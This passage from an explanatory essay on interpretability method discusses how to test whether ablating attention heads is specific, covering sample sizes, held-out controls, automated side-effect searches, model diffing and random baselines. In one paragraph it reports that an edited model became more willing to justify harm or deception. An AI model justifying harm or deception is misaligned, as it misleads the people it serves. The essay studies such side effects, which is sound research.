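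*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were enough to reliably rank two models that differ by 5 points, with every question-selection method tested. But ranking two models correctly most of the time is easier than ruling out a loss.

Showing that an ablation leaves a control task unaffected can take hundreds or thousands of questions. Suppose the ablation changes a tenth of the answers, equally often for better and for worse, so that there is no real loss in accuracy. About 420 questions then give an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of zero. A margin of 2 points requires about 2,600 questions.

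An 80% chance of passing per control is also too low for a long list. With 20 unaffected controls, all would pass only about 1% of the time, so the lab would nearly always find at least one inconclusive control, even for a perfectly specific set of heads. With about 820 questions per control, each has a 99% chance of passing, and all 20 would pass 82% of the time.

The margin should depend on the task. A 5-point loss may hardly matter on spelling but could be serious on refusing dangerous requests. The lab should publish the margins before it runs the test, because it could make almost any result look harmless by widening them afterwards.

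### Controls that the method has not met

A lab that tries several sets of attention heads will tend to keep the one with the best scores on its control tasks. Those scores then overstate how specific the heads are. So the lab should split its control tasks into two groups, using one while it chooses the heads and the type of ablation, and the other only after it has made those choices. If it then changes the heads because of the results on the second group, it needs new control tasks.

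The kind of data a lab holds out determines what its result can show. New questions from the same tasks can show whether the lab overfitted to particular questions, and new wordings can show whether it overfitted to a template. In RAVEL, for example, features found in the early layers worked poorly on new entities, which a test on the training entities could have missed. Only new tasks can show whether intervening on the heads leaves intact the abilities that the lab did not consider when choosing those heads.

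Keeping control tasks secret can help when several groups work on the same problem. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents, keeps its official tasks hidden so that developers cannot optimise for them. An outside group could similarly run hidden control tasks on edited or steered models that developers submit, and return the results without revealing the questions.

### Searching for unexpected effects

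Randomly drawing control tasks is a slow way to find rare damage. A researcher can instead compare the model's outputs before and after an intervention and look for differences that nobody predicted. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that a fixed evaluation can detect only what it was designed to measure.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated such a search in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They group a large bank of prompts by topic and let both models answer each prompt freely. For each group, they give a language model about 20 pairs of answers, and it generates a hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another model scores how well a new answer fits the hypothesis's description of each model, without being told which one wrote the answer.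 They keep the hypothesis only if these scores separate the two models on prompts not used to generate it, after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

To check the method, Pope and colleagues secretly gave a model one of 36 personalities through its instructions. In every run, at least one group of prompts about a different personality revealed the hidden one, and on average 65% of such groups did. They then tested three real interventions. The table gives the number of hypotheses that survived, averaged over three runs.

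| Intervention | Personality prompts (135 hypotheses) | Prompts about people and groups (50) | Prompts about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model often drifted to the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about an entertainer. The edits had included facts such as the capital of Albania, so a direct link is plausible. The model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test with yes/no questions about personality showed almost no change, so a researcher who used only that control would have missed these changes. But the experiment included no comparison with ten random changes of equal size, so some of the drift could be a general effect of disturbing the weights.

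The unlearning results show how much a search depends on its prompts. With personality prompts alone, the unlearned model would have seemed free of side effects. On prompts about people and groups, it more often left answers incomplete or got facts wrong, although the difference was mild. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss failures that are rare or need an unusual prompt.

Another way to look for differences is to compare the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next token. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), small shifts in these probabilities can reveal what fine-tuning changed, even on text unrelated to the new behaviour. This could make finding the right prompt less important.

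A method that is sensitive to differences may also report some that don't exist. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests for this by applying its method for comparing two models' internal representations to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and finds no meaningful difference. The arithmetic lab could run the same check, and also search for differences after ablating five random heads. Any difference that appears both there and after ablating the chosen heads is not specific to the chosen heads.

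The lab should keep the results of a search separate from its random sample. Failures found by searching can refute a claim, but they do not show what share of tasks the ablation affects.

### Publishing every effect

Suppose the lab then tests 60 tasks drawn at random from its list. Fifty-seven are unaffected, two are inconclusive, and the score on reading bus timetables falls by 14 points. With one affected task out of 60, the upper bound on the affected share is about 8%. If the lab cautiously counts the two inconclusive tasks as affected, the bound rises to about 12%. The lab can now replace its original claim with the claim that ablating these five heads harms calculation and the ordering of numbers, and probably lowers scores by more than 5 points on no more than about an eighth of the other tasks on the list.

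An average would hide the result for timetables, so the lab should publish the effect on each task, along with the task's starting score, number of questions and uncertainty interval. Ong and colleagues did this for 67 behaviours. They also gave the smallest effect they could detect, so readers can tell a small effect from a test too insensitive to detect a larger one.

Each row needs comparison rows for random heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a real case that resembles the lab's, with five heads chosen for their effect on a copying task. On new copying examples, the heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws matched it. But the chosen heads also affected arithmetic, the control task. Their effect on copying was only 0.139 nats larger than their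 effect on arithmetic, which is within the typical range of this difference for random heads (−0.130 to 0.163). The heads clearly matter, but the evidence that they matter specifically for copying is weak, and the paper calls this part of its result suggestive. If the paper had compared the chosen heads with random ones on copying alone, they would have seemed specific to copying.

For whole circuits, the website Mechanistic Validity, in *D06 — Cross-Task Transfer*, proposes a matrix with every pair of tasks. Each entry is

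transfer from A to B = (score of A's circuit on task B) ÷ (score of B's own circuit on task B)

If the circuit for picking names scores 30 on verb agreement and the circuit for verb agreement scores 60 on the same task, the transfer is 50%. Mechanistic Validity counts transfer above 80% as a strong shared mechanism and transfer below 20% as distinct circuits. These thresholds also need a comparison, because a circuit that contains most of the model, like some of the large component circuits that Li and Subramani found, would transfer to almost any task, whether or not the tasks shared a method. Random circuits of the same size would show how much transfer to expect from size alone.

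### Where the range of tasks comes from

All of this relies on a list of tasks, but tasks have no natural population to sample from. Nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do, the way a pollster has an electoral roll. *SQBench* states that its 220 tasks are not a statistically representative sample of real work, and the same is surely true of most benchmarks.

Even the number of tasks is partly arbitrary. Suppose 20 of the lab's 400 tasks, or 5%, depend on the size of numbers. If somebody splits each of these into five narrower tasks, 100 of the 480 tasks now on the list depend on the size of numbers. The share has risen to 21%, although the model is the same.

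This objection rules out claims about the share of "all tasks", but not claims about a published list. Readers can check the list, add to it, or recalculate the share with different weights. Sometimes there is a more natural population to sample. For example, a company that runs a chatbot can draw at random from the requests people send. The bound then applies to the share of requests that the intervention affects, which does not depend on how anybody divides requests into tasks. This share would change if people used the chatbot differently, and it gives little weight to rare but dangerous requests, which need their own controls.

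### Whether anyone can say which controls are near

How similar two tasks are depends on the measure. Reading a bus timetable is similar to doing a sum if the measure is whether both contain numerals, but not if it is subject matter. In RAVEL, a city's time zone and continent were hard to separate with ordinary training, while its language and continent were not, although the first pair may seem no more closely related than the second.

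Each control should resemble the target task in the respect that its rival explanation concerns, so the procedure does not need a single scale of distance. If the rival explanation is about format, only the format has to match. Controls drawn at random need no measure of similarity. Similarity is still useful for deciding where to search, and researchers can use several measures of it at once, including the text features that Su and colleagues used to predict damage from unlearning. If a task is similar to the target on one measure but not on another, that is a reason to test it.

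### The cost of testing

With 60 controls of 820 questions each, the lab has to ask both the ablated model and the intact one about 49,000 questions. Repeating the test for 20 random sets of heads adds about a million answers. That is manageable for short answers from a small model, but long answers from a large one would take a lot of compute. Steering is even harder to test, since Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 answers per model for their matrix.

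A lab can spend less by first testing the rival explanations that most threaten its claim. A single control task, putting years in order, was enough to refute the claim about arithmetic. A lab that starts with 60 random tasks might spend far more to learn the same thing. Automated searches are also fairly cheap. Pope and colleagues put the cost at about $0.09 per hypothesis, or about $18 for the 200 hypotheses for one intervention, though more expensive models would raise it.

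Fewer controls may also be enough if side effects follow a few common patterns. Ong and colleagues estimate that the effects in each of their matrices vary along about five independent dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled versions of the same data. A handful of behaviours, one for each pattern, might reveal most of the side effects of a new vector. But researchers must first measure a large matrix to identify those patterns, and a new kind of intervention may have different patterns.

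A lab that runs out of money can also make a smaller claim. It needs only two tasks, rather than 60, to show that ablating certain heads harms addition but not recall of capital cities.

### Specific enough for what

A developer may care only whether removing a mechanism harms the tasks their product performs. For example, someone who wants to remove arithmetic from a translation app needs to know whether the app will still translate well, but not whether it can still handle timetables.

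The intended use is therefore a good basis for choosing the range of control tasks. The developer can draw controls from the texts that people translate and set the margin at the smallest loss of quality that users would notice. Numbers would need extra controls, because contracts and recipes are full of them and a translation that changes a price is worse than a clumsy one. Passing these tests would show that the heads are safe to remove from this app, but not that they do only arithmetic. If the developer later lets the app answer questions about train times, it will need to test the heads again.
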